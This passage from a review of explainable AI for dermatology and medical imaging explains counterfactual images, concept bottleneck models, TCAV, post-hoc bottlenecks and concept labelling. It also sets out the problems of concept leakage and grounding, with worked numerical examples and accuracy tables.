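Both safety benefits in the review came from designs that made clinicians compare alternatives. Cabitza, Natali and colleagues showed 16 readers similar past cases instead of a heatmap, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues showed ten clinicians evidence for and against a diagnosis, which improved their accuracy and helped them match their trust to the quality of the advice.

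Ud Din and colleagues suggest that such designs work because clinicians have to weigh the alternatives instead of passively viewing a highlighted area. This is plausible, since people with confirmation bias tend not to look for evidence against their diagnosis, but two studies with 26 participants in total are not enough to establish it.

Another alternative is a counterfactual image, which shows how the original would have to change for the AI to give a different diagnosis. *GANterfactual* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2022) used such images to explain a network that classified chest X-rays as normal or showing pneumonia. When the network detected pneumonia, the counterfactual image showed the same chest with clearer lungs. A viewer could compare the two and see that the cloudiness mattered, whereas a heatmap would show only where to look.

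To make these images, the researchers trained one image generator to turn normal X-rays into pneumonia X-rays and another to do the reverse. The training rewarded realistic images and required that converting an image there and back should restore the original, which discouraged unnecessary changes. The researchers then added a penalty based on the classifier's own output:

penalty = (p(normal) − target for normal)² + (p(pneumonia) − target for pneumonia)²

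Suppose the generator is turning a normal X-ray into one with pneumonia, so the target probabilities are 0 for normal and 1 for pneumonia. If the classifier gives the new image probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, the penalty is 0.3² + (−0.3)² = 0.18, and further training pushes it towards zero. With this penalty, 94.7% of the generated images changed the classifier's answer. Without it, only 37.8% did, because the generator had learned what usually distinguishes the two kinds of X-ray rather than what this classifier relied on.

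The researchers then recruited 122 people online who were not medical experts, and analysed the results of 118, excluding four who had not engaged seriously. They randomly divided the participants into three groups. One group saw counterfactual images, another saw highlighting produced by LIME, and the third saw highlighting produced by layer-wise relevance propagation (a method that traces the score back through the network). The participants had to predict how the network would classify X-rays and describe what they thought it paid attention to. They also rated the explanations and their trust in the system.

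Ud Din and colleagues report that the counterfactual images did significantly better than both kinds of highlighting on understanding, trust and satisfaction. They describe the experiment as the most rigorous evaluation in their review, partly because its researchers calculated the sample size they needed in advance. However, the participants were predicting the network's output, not diagnosing pneumonia. Higher trust can also be harmful when the network is wrong. The experiment is good evidence that counterfactual images help laypeople understand a classifier, but it did not test whether the images help clinicians reject a wrong diagnosis.

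## How do concept-based explanations work?

Developers can explain a diagnosis in concepts by building a model that predicts the concepts first and bases its diagnosis on them, or by searching an ordinary trained network for signs that it represents them. The first approach lets clinicians correct the predicted concepts, but it requires images labelled with those concepts and sometimes makes the diagnosis less accurate.

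### From image to concepts to diagnosis

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave this design its name and standard form. Their model splits the diagnosis into two functions:

concept scores = g(image)

diagnosis = f(concept scores) = f(g(image))

The function g is a neural network that turns the image into one score per concept, and f is usually a much smaller function that turns those scores into a diagnosis. If the concepts are the seven criteria of the seven-point checklist, g reduces the 150,528 numbers in a photograph to seven scores. f receives only those scores, so two lesions with the same scores get the same diagnosis, however different they look.

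A developer can convert most networks into a concept bottleneck model by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and training each unit to match that concept's label. The training images need concept labels as well as diagnoses. A network that predicts the concepts and the diagnosis side by side is not a bottleneck, because changing a concept score would not change the diagnosis.

Koh and colleagues tested the design on two tasks. One was to grade osteoarthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The other was to identify 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs, using 112 concepts such as wing colour.

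### Independent, sequential and joint training

In independent training, g learns to predict the labelled concepts from images, while f separately learns to predict the diagnosis from the true concept labels. In use, f receives g's predictions instead, including mistakes that f was not trained to handle.

In sequential training, g is trained first, and f is then trained on g's predictions. If g is poor at detecting streaks, f can learn to give the streak score less weight.

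Joint training adjusts both functions at once to minimise

diagnosis error + λ × sum of the concept errors

The number λ sets how much weight training gives to matching the concept labels. A large λ keeps the scores close to their labels, while a small one lets g produce scores that stray from them if this improves the diagnosis. When λ is zero, the model is an ordinary network, and nothing in its training ties the scores to the concepts they are named after.

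| Training | Knee error (grades, on a scale from 0 to 3) | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee task, and the sequential version matched the ordinary network with about a quarter of the training data. On the bird task, the bottleneck increased error by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. Knee grading suits the design unusually well because radiologists use these same concepts to assign the grade. Melanoma suits it less well because the final diagnosis comes from a laboratory examination of the tissue, and some melanomas show few checklist features.

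A bottleneck can also make a model less dependent on shortcuts. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, and the bottleneck models misidentified between 48.2% and 49.6%. Many species share a concept such as a black wing, so the concept predictor g was trained on it against many backgrounds and was less likely to associate it with any one of them. Koh and colleagues do not expect this benefit from every set of concepts.

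### Correcting a concept

A clinician who disagrees with a concept score can overwrite it and have f recompute the diagnosis, which Koh and colleagues call an intervention. The table shows an invented example in which f is the seven-point checklist, a criterion counts as present if its score is at least 0.5, and a lesion with three or more points is suspicious.

| Criterion | Model's score | Points | Points after correction |
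|---|---|---|---|
| Atypical pigment network | 0.85 | 2 | 2 |
| Blue-white veil | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Atypical vascular pattern | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Irregular streaks | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Irregular dots or globules | 0.40 | 0 | 1 |
| Irregular blotches | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Regression structures | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 2 (not suspicious) | 3 (suspicious) |

The model detects only an atypical network, so the lesion is one point below the threshold for "suspicious". The dermatologist looks again and sees brown globules of uneven size at one edge. She raises the score for dots or globules from 0.40 to 1, and the result changes to "suspicious".

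A trained f learns its own weights and often uses the scores without rounding. If this model multiplied each feature's raw score by its checklist points, the total would be 2.7 before the correction and 3.3 after. The result would still flip, but 1.0 of the original 2.7 points would come from six features the model scored as probably absent. An explanation that listed only "atypical pigment network" would leave out more than a third of that total.

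Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the labels in the dataset. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. When they corrected all ten, the independently trained model had the lowest error, because its f had learned from true concept labels. But in a joint model with a λ of only 0.01, corrections slightly increased the error. High diagnostic accuracy therefore does not guarantee that corrections will reduce a model's error, and developers have to test this separately.

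The simulation also assumes that the corrections are right, but clinicians often disagree about which features a lesion shows, so one dermatologist might consider another's correction a mistake. Intervention could even introduce a new form of confirmation bias, if a clinician adjusted the concepts until the model produced the diagnosis she already favored.

### Testing an ordinary network for a concept

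Hospitals and companies already have many networks without a concept bottleneck. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which measures whether an already trained network is sensitive to a concept.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether blue-white veils raise a network's melanoma score. She collects some images with a veil and some random images, runs both sets through the network and records the activations, which are the numbers one layer produces for each image. She then trains a classifier to separate the two sets of activations with a flat boundary. The concept activation vector, v, is the direction perpendicular to that boundary, pointing towards the veil images.

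For each melanoma image, the method calculates how quickly the melanoma score would rise if the activations moved slightly in that direction:

S(image) = gradient of the melanoma score with respect to the activations · v

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products. In a layer with only two activations, a gradient of (0.6, −0.2) and a vector of (0.8, 0.6) give S = 0.48 − 0.12 = 0.36. This is positive, so a stronger veil signal would raise the score. The TCAV score is the share of images for which this is true:

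TCAV score = number of melanoma images with S > 0 ÷ number of melanoma images

If S is positive for 80 of 100 melanoma images, the TCAV score is 0.8. A tiny positive S counts as much as a large one, so this score does not mean that veils account for 80% of the diagnosis. Even a meaningless set of images produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues typically repeat the procedure 500 times with different random images and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5.

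The TCAV score describes how the network treats melanoma images as a class, so a dermatologist can't use it to learn why one lesion received its diagnosis. The method is applied after the network has been trained, and the example images of a concept can come from outside the training data. For one everyday concept, 30 pictures from a search engine were enough.

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on networks that could recognise objects from either the picture or a caption printed on it. They removed the captions to find out which of the two each network used, and the TCAV scores closely matched the results. When 50 online workers judged the same question from heatmaps, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were very confident roughly as often when wrong as when right.

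The researchers also tested a network that graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. For the most severe grade, the network was sensitive to the features that doctors use. For mild disease, it was also sensitive to a type of aneurysm more typical of moderate disease, and it often overestimated the severity of mild cases. The doctor they consulted wanted the model to give this feature less weight, but TCAV only measures sensitivity and cannot change it.

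### Turning an ordinary network into a bottleneck

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, made such changes possible by building a bottleneck out of concept activation vectors. They take the activations a from near the end of a trained network and calculate a score for each concept i from its vector vᵢ:

concept scoreᵢ = (a · vᵢ) ÷ (length of vᵢ)²

A new linear function then multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results to give the diagnosis. The original network does not change, and its training images don't need concept labels. For skin lesions, Yuksekgonul and colleagues took eight concepts from derm7pt, learned each from 50 pairs of images, and applied them to a network trained on HAM10000, another collection of dermoscopic images.

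The accuracy measure is the AUC, the share of all malignant–benign pairs in which the malignant lesion gets the higher score. On HAM10000, the original network scored 0.963 and the bottleneck 0.947. The gap was wider on ISIC, a different collection, where the original network scored 0.821 and the bottleneck 0.736.

To recover the lost accuracy, they added a residual term, r, which uses all the activations directly:

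final score = weighted sum of concept scores + r(a)

They train r after fixing the concept part, so it learns whatever the eight concepts miss. Adding r raised the AUC to 0.962 on HAM10000 and 0.801 on ISIC. However, nothing in r corresponds to a named concept. If a dermatologist sets the veil score to zero, r may still respond to the veil in the image. Koh and colleagues had already pointed out this drawback for any path that bypasses the concepts.

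Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that their residual, the part of the model that doesn't use named concepts, changed predictions only where the concepts had given the wrong answer, but they acknowledge that it may dominate when the concepts are insufficient. Software could show clinicians the diagnosis with and without the residual, so that they can see when it changes the result.

The weights of the linear function also let developers see and edit how the model treats every patient. In *SkinCon*, Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) built a post-hoc bottleneck to distinguish malignant from benign skin disease. Ulcers had a weight of +1.19 and black colour +0.75, as a dermatologist might expect. Scars had a weight of −0.71, so their presence counts against cancer, although skin cancers can return near the scar of an earlier operation. A developer who considered this dangerous could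 set the weight for scars to zero.

### Labels from experts

The most direct way to get concept labels is to have a dermatologist look at each image. Experts labelled the two older dermoscopy collections, PH2 and derm7pt, for features related to melanoma. The derm7pt collection accompanies Kawahara, Daneshvar and colleagues (2018), *7-Point Checklist and Skin Lesion Classification using Multi-Task Multi-Modal Neural Nets*. SkinCon covers skin disease in general and uses ordinary clinical photographs.

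| Collection | Images | Concepts | Who or what supplied the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PH2 | 200 | 7 | Experts |
| Derm7pt | 1,011 | 7 | Experts |
| SkinCon | 3,886 | 48 | One dermatologist, with checks by others |
| SkinLex | 20,411 | 48 | Clinicians, or a language model reading experts' captions |

Labelling images with concepts takes a lot of work. For SkinCon, a dermatologist with six years' experience considered 48 concepts in each of 3,886 images, over 186,000 yes-or-no decisions in total. Even so, only 22 of the concepts appear in at least 50 of the 3,230 images in its main part. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026) removed duplicates from that part, leaving 2,217 images, of which 242 show dark skin.

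The labels are also less certain than they appear. Daneshjou and colleagues report that dermatologists who independently labelled a sample agreed with the original labels 94% of the time. But the original labeller marked only about three concepts per image. If the figure counts all 48 decisions per image, 6% disagreement is about three concepts, as many as the original labeller marked. Two labellers who each marked three different concepts would still agree on 42 of the 48, or 88%.

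*Multi-Dataset Diagnostic Utility of Clinical Visual Concepts in AI Systems for Dermatology* (Wermelinger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2026) combined SkinCon with three other collections to form a larger dataset, SkinLex. Two of the four collections had concept labels. For the other two, a language model extracted concepts from captions and other text. Captions rarely mention what is absent, so a concept that isn't mentioned may still be present in the image.

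### Labels from image-text models and language models

An image-text model can label images with concepts, so an expert doesn't have to examine each one. It turns images and phrases into lists of numbers and learns to give matching pairs similar lists. A developer can then score a photograph for "blue-white veil" by comparing the photograph's list with the phrase's list.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues found CLIP, a general-purpose model, less reliable for specialised concepts. MONET is a version for dermatology. Its developers trained it on 105,550 image-text pairs from medical articles and textbooks, according to *Synthesized clinical notes enable training robust multimodal AI models*. *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma* reports that MONET labelled concepts in clinical images more accurately than models trained on expert labels, and that dermatologists verified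 its labels.

Image-text models can label large image collections quickly. *Multimodal "Toolkit" Enhances AI Detection of Skin Lesions* (Practical Dermatology, 2025) reports that the MILK10k dataset has 10,480 images of 5,240 lesions, and Wermelinger and colleagues note that its concept scores come from such a model. Laboratory examination confirmed more than 95% of the dataset's diagnoses, but this does not measure the accuracy of the concept scores.

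Language models can also propose the concepts. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* that the models' lists for skin images often included concepts that a camera cannot record, such as "warm to the touch", or that were absent from the data, such as "medical report".

De Santis and colleagues start from what a trained network has already learned. They use a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break its activations down into patterns that tend to occur separately. For each pattern, the AI model GPT-4.1 compares ten images that strongly activate it with ten that don't and proposes a name. GPT-4.1 then labels up to about 1,000 images as having or lacking that concept, and the researchers use these labels to train a new bottleneck.

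Naming a concept cost $0.02 and labelling it $0.14, so the 73 concepts for one dermoscopy collection cost about $12. The labels are uncertain, since no dermatologist checked them and some names, such as terms for skin tone, made little sense for the diagnosis. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) similarly extracts concepts from a trained network and has a multimodal language model name them. Concept grounding is the separate problem of whether a concept's score responds to the feature in its name.

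### Showing where each concept lies

A score for "streaks" does not show where the streaks are, so it is hard for a clinician to check. Chanda and colleagues add the location afterwards with Grad-CAM, while some recent systems build localization into the model.

*ViConEx-Med*, by Patrício, Teixeira and Neves (2025), is a vision transformer with a separate set of numbers for each concept. The model updates each set using the image patches relevant to its concept, and a record of which patches it used helps form that concept's map. Training requires labels for whether each concept is present, but not outlines of where it appears. The system reports colours or structures rather than a diagnosis because Patrício and colleagues intend it to help decide which patients to refer.

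On four collections of skin images, the full version detected concepts with 84.9% to 88.2% accuracy, compared with 84.9% to 87.4% for ResNet50 trained on the same concepts. The overlap between the maps and the correct regions was 0.73 to 0.79, where 1 is perfect. A clinician has less to guess with a map labelled "blue-grey" than with an unlabelled heatmap. However, the tests on three of the four collections covered only colours, which are easier to check than an atypical network.

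*Beyond Heatmaps* (Hossain, Amirli and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that needs no concept labels. It cuts each image into overlapping patches and looks for visual patterns that recur across the training images. A small network then combines the patterns into a diagnosis, and the system draws boxes around the patches where the most important patterns appear. In a deletion test, the system's ranking of the patterns did better than a random order.

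The system finds patterns that help with the diagnosis, but these may not match features that dermatologists recognise. The researchers named the patterns afterwards by looking at examples, using names such as "dark-lesion-like".

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Tool Bottleneck Framework for Clinically-Informed and Interpretable Medical Image Understanding*, use a dedicated tool for each feature. Their seven dermatology tools include one that outlines the lesion and others that map the pigment network, streaks and brown pigment. A medical AI model selects three tools for each image, and a small neural network learns to diagnose from their maps without access to the photograph. This network has no simple weights that show how much each tool matters, so Liu and colleagues estimate a tool's importance by removing it and observing how the result changes.

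### How much accuracy do concept models lose?

The table compares the AUC of several concept-based systems with that of ordinary networks on the same skin images. Hossain and colleagues tested their system with different underlying networks, two of which are in the table.

| System | Images | Concept-based | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuksekgonul and colleagues, concepts only | HAM10000 | 0.947 | 0.963 |
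| Same system with residual | HAM10000 | 0.962 | 0.963 |
| Same system, concepts only | ISIC | 0.736 | 0.821 |
| Same system with residual | ISIC | 0.801 | 0.821 |
| Hossain and colleagues, ResNet50 | HAM10000 | 0.923 | 0.891 |
| Same system, ResNet50 | Derm7pt | 0.868 | 0.828 |
| Same system, ResNet50 | PH2 | 0.960 | 0.903 |
| Same system, MobileNet-V2 | HAM10000 | 0.892 | 0.912 |
| Same system, MobileNet-V2 | Derm7pt | 0.830 | 0.901 |
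| Same system, MobileNet-V2 | PH2 | 0.913 | 0.943 |
| Liu and colleagues, malignant or benign | ISIC 2017 | 0.775 | 0.784 |
| Same system, melanocytic or not | ISIC 2017 | 0.917 | 0.912 |

Hossain and colleagues emphasise a 3.7% improvement over ResNet50, but this is an average that includes a set of everyday photographs. Their method made MobileNet-V2 worse on all three skin collections, and on derm7pt the ordinary MobileNet-V2 beat every version of their system. The PH2 results are also fragile, because the test set was only 30 images (15% of 200).

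The number of concepts in an explanation also affects accuracy. De Santis and colleagues' original network classified 79.4% of dermoscopic images correctly into seven diagnoses. Their bottleneck reached 72.8% when about five concepts had to account for 95% of each decision, and an average of 75.5% when they also allowed longer explanations. An earlier method that used concepts proposed by a language model reached 61.4% with the shorter explanations. Short explanations are easier to read, but with them the two methods were 6.6 and 18 percentage points less accurate than the original network. Longer explanations allow more concept leakage, in which the concept scores carry information about the diagnosis beyond what the concepts mean.

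A concept model can lose accuracy because it detects the concepts badly or because the concepts do not contain enough information for the diagnosis. Wermelinger and colleagues tested the second cause by predicting the diagnosis from the SkinLex concept labels alone. Their best model reached an AUC of 0.856 across nine broad groups of skin disease, compared with 0.891 for a model that used features extracted from the images. No network had to detect the concepts, so poor detection cannot explain the gap, but errors in the labels may account for part of it.

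Adding more concepts of the same kind may not close this gap. Wermelinger and colleagues could remove up to 18 of the 48 concepts without significantly lowering the AUC, but only eight by a stricter measure. Using only shapes or only colours reduced accuracy sharply, so the variety of the concepts mattered more than their number. Dropping redundant concepts would save dermatologists labelling time. However, only 2.3% of the SkinLex records are melanomas, and a feature that adds little across nine groups of disease may still be essential for distinguishing an early melanoma from a mole.

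## What can a concept-based explanation guarantee, and where does the guarantee fail?

A concept bottleneck model guarantees that its diagnosis depends on the image only through its concept scores. A heatmap has no such guarantee, because the model doesn't compute the diagnosis from the heatmap. But the guarantee doesn't ensure that a score for "streaks" responds to streaks, that the listed concepts are enough for a diagnosis, or that the diagnosis is right. It fails if a model displays concepts but also uses other information from the image to make the diagnosis.

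### Equal scores, equal diagnoses

In the notation of Koh and colleagues, where g computes the concept scores and f the diagnosis, the guarantee is that

if g(image A) = g(image B), then f(g(image A)) = f(g(image B))

Suppose a strict bottleneck, meaning one with no other route from the image to the diagnosis, calls one lesion a melanoma and another a nevus. At least one concept score must then differ, and a dermatologist can find it by comparing the two lists. She can also calculate what a correction will do. If f is a weighted sum,

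change in melanoma score = weight of the concept × change in the concept's score

If irregular streaks have a weight of 0.8, lowering their score from 0.9 to 0 reduces the melanoma score by 0.72, whatever else the photograph contains. In a real example from De Santis and colleagues, their bottleneck model wrongly diagnosed a skin lesion as basal cell carcinoma after scoring "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" as present. When they set that score to zero, the model gave the correct diagnosis.

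This works only if the screen shows every score exactly as f receives it. A screen that shows "present" for any score above 0.5 hides differences that can change the diagnosis.

Grad-CAM has neither property. In the earlier four-cell example, weighted sums of 1.6, −0.7, 1.0 and −0.8 gave a melanoma score of 0.275. A second lesion with sums of 1.6, −1.7, 1.0 and −1.8 would score −0.225. Grad-CAM replaces negative values with zero, so both lesions would have the same heatmap, even though a model with a cut-off of zero would classify the first as melanoma and the second as benign.

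Integrated Gradients comes closer because its completeness means that two identical maps imply equal scores, as long as the software keeps the minus signs and doesn't rescale the colours. But by Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, the map can't reliably show how a change to the lesion would affect the score. A dermatologist also can't correct a heatmap and have the model recompute its diagnosis, because erasing a warm-coloured patch changes only the heatmap.

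### Meaningless, missing and mistaken concepts

A bottleneck can satisfy the guarantee with meaningless concepts. De Santis and colleagues replaced the bird-species concepts in VLG-CBM, an existing method, with random phrases such as "bird pizza". An object detector looked for each phrase only in photographs of the species linked to it. The bottleneck was almost as accurate as the ordinary network and needed only one or two phrases per decision. It still met the guarantee, because any two photographs with the same phrase scores got the same predicted species.

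The random phrases worked because of how the detector labelled the images. If it marks "bird pizza" only in photographs of one species, learning to detect the pizza is almost the same as learning to recognise the species. A developer who labelled blue-white veils only in photographs of melanomas would make the same mistake, and the veil score would in effect be a melanoma score. When De Santis and colleagues had the detector check every image for every phrase, accuracy fell substantially. Real concepts then did only slightly better than random ones, and only when explanations were short.

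The list of concepts may also be incomplete. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring What Matters* with two types of cartoon robot, using their own rule to link body parts to type. One set of concepts named only the foot shapes in the training images, and 40% of the test robots had other shapes. After the researchers had corrected every listed concept, the bottleneck classified 92% of the robots with familiar feet correctly, but only 77% of the others. A dermatologist would have the same problem with a melanoma whose only warning sign lies outside the seven criteria, because correcting the listed concepts can't add a missing feature.

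Small errors in the scores also add up. If a model gets each of m concepts wrong at a rate of ε, and the errors are independent, then

share of images with at least one wrong concept = 1 − (1 − ε)^m

If a model has a 10% error rate on each of seven criteria and the errors are independent, it will get at least one criterion wrong on 52% of lesions. Real errors tend to cluster, which lowers the figure. Skirzyński and colleagues also used a concept bottleneck model to check Sudoku boards, with 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. The model classified 97.5% of the concepts correctly but got at least one wrong on a quarter of the boards.

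### How scores of 0.51 and 0.59 can encode a diagnosis

Concept leakage occurs when a score carries information about the diagnosis that isn't part of the concept's meaning. Suppose a model has a single concept, the blue-white veil, and the screen shows "present" for any score of 0.5 or more. Both lesions in the table have a veil.

| Lesion | Veil score | On the screen | Diagnosis by f | Diagnosis after the dermatologist enters 1 |
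|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 0.59 | Present | Melanoma | Melanoma |
| Nevus | 0.51 | Present | Nevus | Melanoma |

In training, melanomas with a veil scored about 0.59 and nevi with a veil about 0.51, so f learned to output "melanoma" for scores above 0.55. Both diagnoses are correct, but the screen shows the same explanation for both, and the veil cannot distinguish them. When the dermatologist confirms the veil by entering 1, f changes the nevus's diagnosis to "melanoma", even though she only confirmed the model's finding.

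*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the reduction in uncertainty about the diagnosis when the exact scores are added to the yes-or-no concepts:

leakage = H(diagnosis | concepts) − H(diagnosis | concepts and scores)

H is uncertainty in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss. If half the lesions in the example are melanomas, "present" leaves one bit of uncertainty and the exact score leaves none, so the leakage is one bit.

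Such a code can arise without anyone designing it. According to *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), graded scores preserve some of the structure of the original image data, which f can then use. For example, a larger or darker lesion might have a slightly higher veil score. Joint training with a small λ can make this worse.

Soon after Koh and colleagues published the design, researchers noticed the problem. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and Bhatt used post-hoc explanations to examine what the concept scores responded to, and found that it did not match the concepts' meaning. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues warned that interpretations of f become unreliable because the scores encode more than the concepts. A large weight on "veil" may reflect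 other information in the veil score. Havasi and colleagues argued in 2022 that leakage also makes corrections unpredictable, since overwriting a score can erase the hidden information along with the error.

Skirzyński and colleagues' experiments support this. In one test, where an image-text model had labelled the robots' concepts, correcting every concept reduced the bottleneck's accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. The researchers then replaced each score with the yes-or-no answer it represented, as if a user had agreed with everything. Accuracy fell by a similar amount even though no answer had changed, so the bottleneck must have relied on the exact scores, as in the example of the two veils.

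They also compared two bottlenecks on derm7pt. One learned from experts' concept labels, and the other was label-free, meaning its developers used automatic methods instead of human annotation. The table shows the share of correct diagnoses for each.

| Concepts corrected per image | Expert labels | Label-free |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0% | 69.7% |
| Up to 1 | 72.5% | 62.4% |
| Up to 2 | 73.6% | 60.0% |
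| Up to 5 | 83.8% | 60.2% |
| All | 83.8% | 68.8% |

A dermatologist who corrected one or two concepts would improve the first model's diagnoses and make the second model's worse, although the two models look equally good in the first row. However, the experiment assumes perfect corrections, as Koh and colleagues' simulation does.

The benefit of corrections also depends on which concepts the user gets right. On the robots, a simulated expert and a language model each judged about 80% of the concepts correctly. The expert's corrections achieved 42% of the improvement that perfect corrections would have brought, and the language model's achieved only 11%. The language model made most of its mistakes on whether the robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

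### Remedies for leakage, and their costs

The most direct remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 before passing it to f, which produces a hard bottleneck. In the two-veil example, f would receive a 1 for both lesions and could no longer distinguish them. Havasi and colleagues proposed a hard bottleneck that predicts the concepts one after another, so that each prediction can use the earlier ones, which helps when features tend to occur together.

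*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) compared three hard bottlenecks, including the one from Havasi and colleagues, with three soft ones, which pass on graded information. The hard bottlenecks had almost no leakage. The table shows how often each type identified the bird or object correctly.

| Images | Hard bottlenecks | Soft bottlenecks | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
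| Pascal-Part (objects and their parts) | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |
| PartImageNet (objects and their parts) | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |

Hard bottlenecks lost no accuracy on the bird dataset but almost all of it on PartImageNet, which has only 40 concepts for 158 classes. A model given the true yes-or-no labels for those concepts reached only about 12% accuracy, so most of the soft models' 71% to 75% must come from information other than which concepts are present. Concept accuracy would not have revealed this problem, because the models scored 98% to 99% on it.

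Rounding also discards uncertainty about whether a concept is present. f could rely less on streaks when their score is 0.51 than when it is 0.99, but rounding turns both scores into 1.

Another approach keeps graded information but limits what it can contain. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) trains the model so that each concept's internal representation can be predicted from that concept alone, which discourages the representation from storing anything else. In Alshami and colleagues' tests, this design had the highest accuracy of any bottleneck on the birds (74%) and on Pascal-Part (83%). But its concept accuracy was 72% and 77%, while the other designs reached at least 95%, so its explanations would contain many more mistakes for a user to correct.

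Developers can also limit the number of concepts behind each decision. De Santis and colleagues found that this reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it. On the birds, their bottleneck was more accurate than a version with random words when three to five concepts explained each decision. With ten or more, the two were about equally accurate, so the concepts' meaning no longer contributed much to accuracy.

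Developers can check for leakage before releasing a model:

- *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the model. The labels are now meaningless, so a model that still predicts well must be leaking. The paper's own method showed no sign of leakage, while a label-free bottleneck leaked strongly.
- *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) starts with the concepts least related to the answer and adds the others one by one. At each step it trains one simple classifier on the true concept labels and another on the model's scores. If the scores predict the answer better than the true labels do, they contain something extra.

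*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues against eliminating leakage, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete and a model without leakage will therefore often be inaccurate. Espinosa Zarlenga considers leakage benign if correcting concepts still improves the predictions, and proposes training models to predict well when every concept has been corrected. One objection is that users can't reconstruct a leaky model's reasoning; he replies that even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions if its list of concepts is incomplete.

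That reply is only partly convincing for medicine. A hard bottleneck with too few concepts may misdiagnose a lesion, but the dermatologist can see which concepts led to the mistake. A leaky model is more likely to get the diagnosis right, but she can't tell how much of it came from the listed features. Espinosa Zarlenga's argument is stronger for a system that only needs to be accurate and respond well to corrections. He also accepts that leakage may help a model exploit shortcuts, though he regards shortcuts as a general problem of neural networks.

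### Named concepts in the wrong place

A concept score can respond to the wrong feature even if it has no leakage, meaning that it carries no hidden information about the diagnosis. For example, a "streaks" score that detects hairs has poor concept grounding.

*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this in dermoscopy. In its post-hoc method, a language model suggests 25 visual concepts for each diagnosis. To map where each concept appears, the software draws a small red circle at each point of a grid, and an image-text model compares every circled image with the concept's name. The method then tries to reconstruct the network's activations from these maps, and the concepts that contribute most to the reconstruction become the explanation.

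On the HAM10000 skin images, the concepts appeared mostly on the lesion's border and the surrounding skin. For melanoma, "surrounding redness" and "scaly patches" appeared on the margin and the skin beside it. For nevi, "irregular shape" formed a ring around the edge, with the pigmented centre left blank. The border is a reasonable place for "irregular shape", but dermatologists rely heavily on the pigment network and colour variation inside the lesion, which the explanations mostly left out.

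The researchers then removed the top concepts from the network's activations and measured how far its performance fell. The score was 0.418 for skin lesions and 0.954 for retinal photographs, where a higher score means the network depended more on the named concepts. The skin network evidently also used a lot of information outside those concepts. Two rival methods scored even lower on skin lesions, at 0.366 and 0.254. The retinal test used a different network, so the type of image may not account for the whole difference between the skin and retinal scores.

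Automatic naming can also produce words with no connection to skin. De Santis and colleagues show how several concept bottleneck models explained the same melanoma. DN-CBM names each concept after the closest word in a general-purpose image-text model, and its explanation consisted of "magnesium" and "ted". It predicted melanoma, but with a confidence of only 0.17, close to the 0.14 of an even guess among the seven diagnoses. For VLG-CBM, the strongest concept was "cancer", which restates the diagnosis instead of explaining it. De Santis and colleagues chose this image to compare the other methods with their own, so it doesn't show how common such explanations are.

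A sensible concept name is not enough either, because the model may have learned the concept from poor labels. De Santis and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's concept labels for birds with human ones. The labels matched 69.5% of the time when GPT-4.1 was given 25 images at once, as in their main experiments, and 74.0% when it was given one at a time. The human labels were unreliable, so these figures may understate GPT-4.1's accuracy. For skin images, there were no expert labels to compare with GPT-4.1's.

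### Testing what a concept score responds to

One way to check grounding is to compute a heatmap for each concept score and compare it with the correct region. Alshami and colleagues used

grounding score = heat inside the correct region ÷ total heat

If a map for "wing" has 10 units of heat and 4 fall on the wing, the score is 0.4. With Grad-CAM, the six bottlenecks averaged 0.26 to 0.40 on birds, 0.11 to 0.17 on PartImageNet, and 0.06 to 0.07 on Pascal-Part. But these low scores are partly due to the heatmaps, because Grad-CAM's coarse grid spreads heat beyond small parts. With Guided Grad-CAM, the same bird models scored 0.53 to 0.68.

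A second test avoids heatmaps by changing the image, using synthetic pictures of birds in which one feature replaces another. The models detected the new feature 28% to 34% of the time, which is worse than chance, and correctly reported the old feature as missing 50% to 61% of the time. On ordinary photographs, five of the six models had a concept accuracy of at least 95%.

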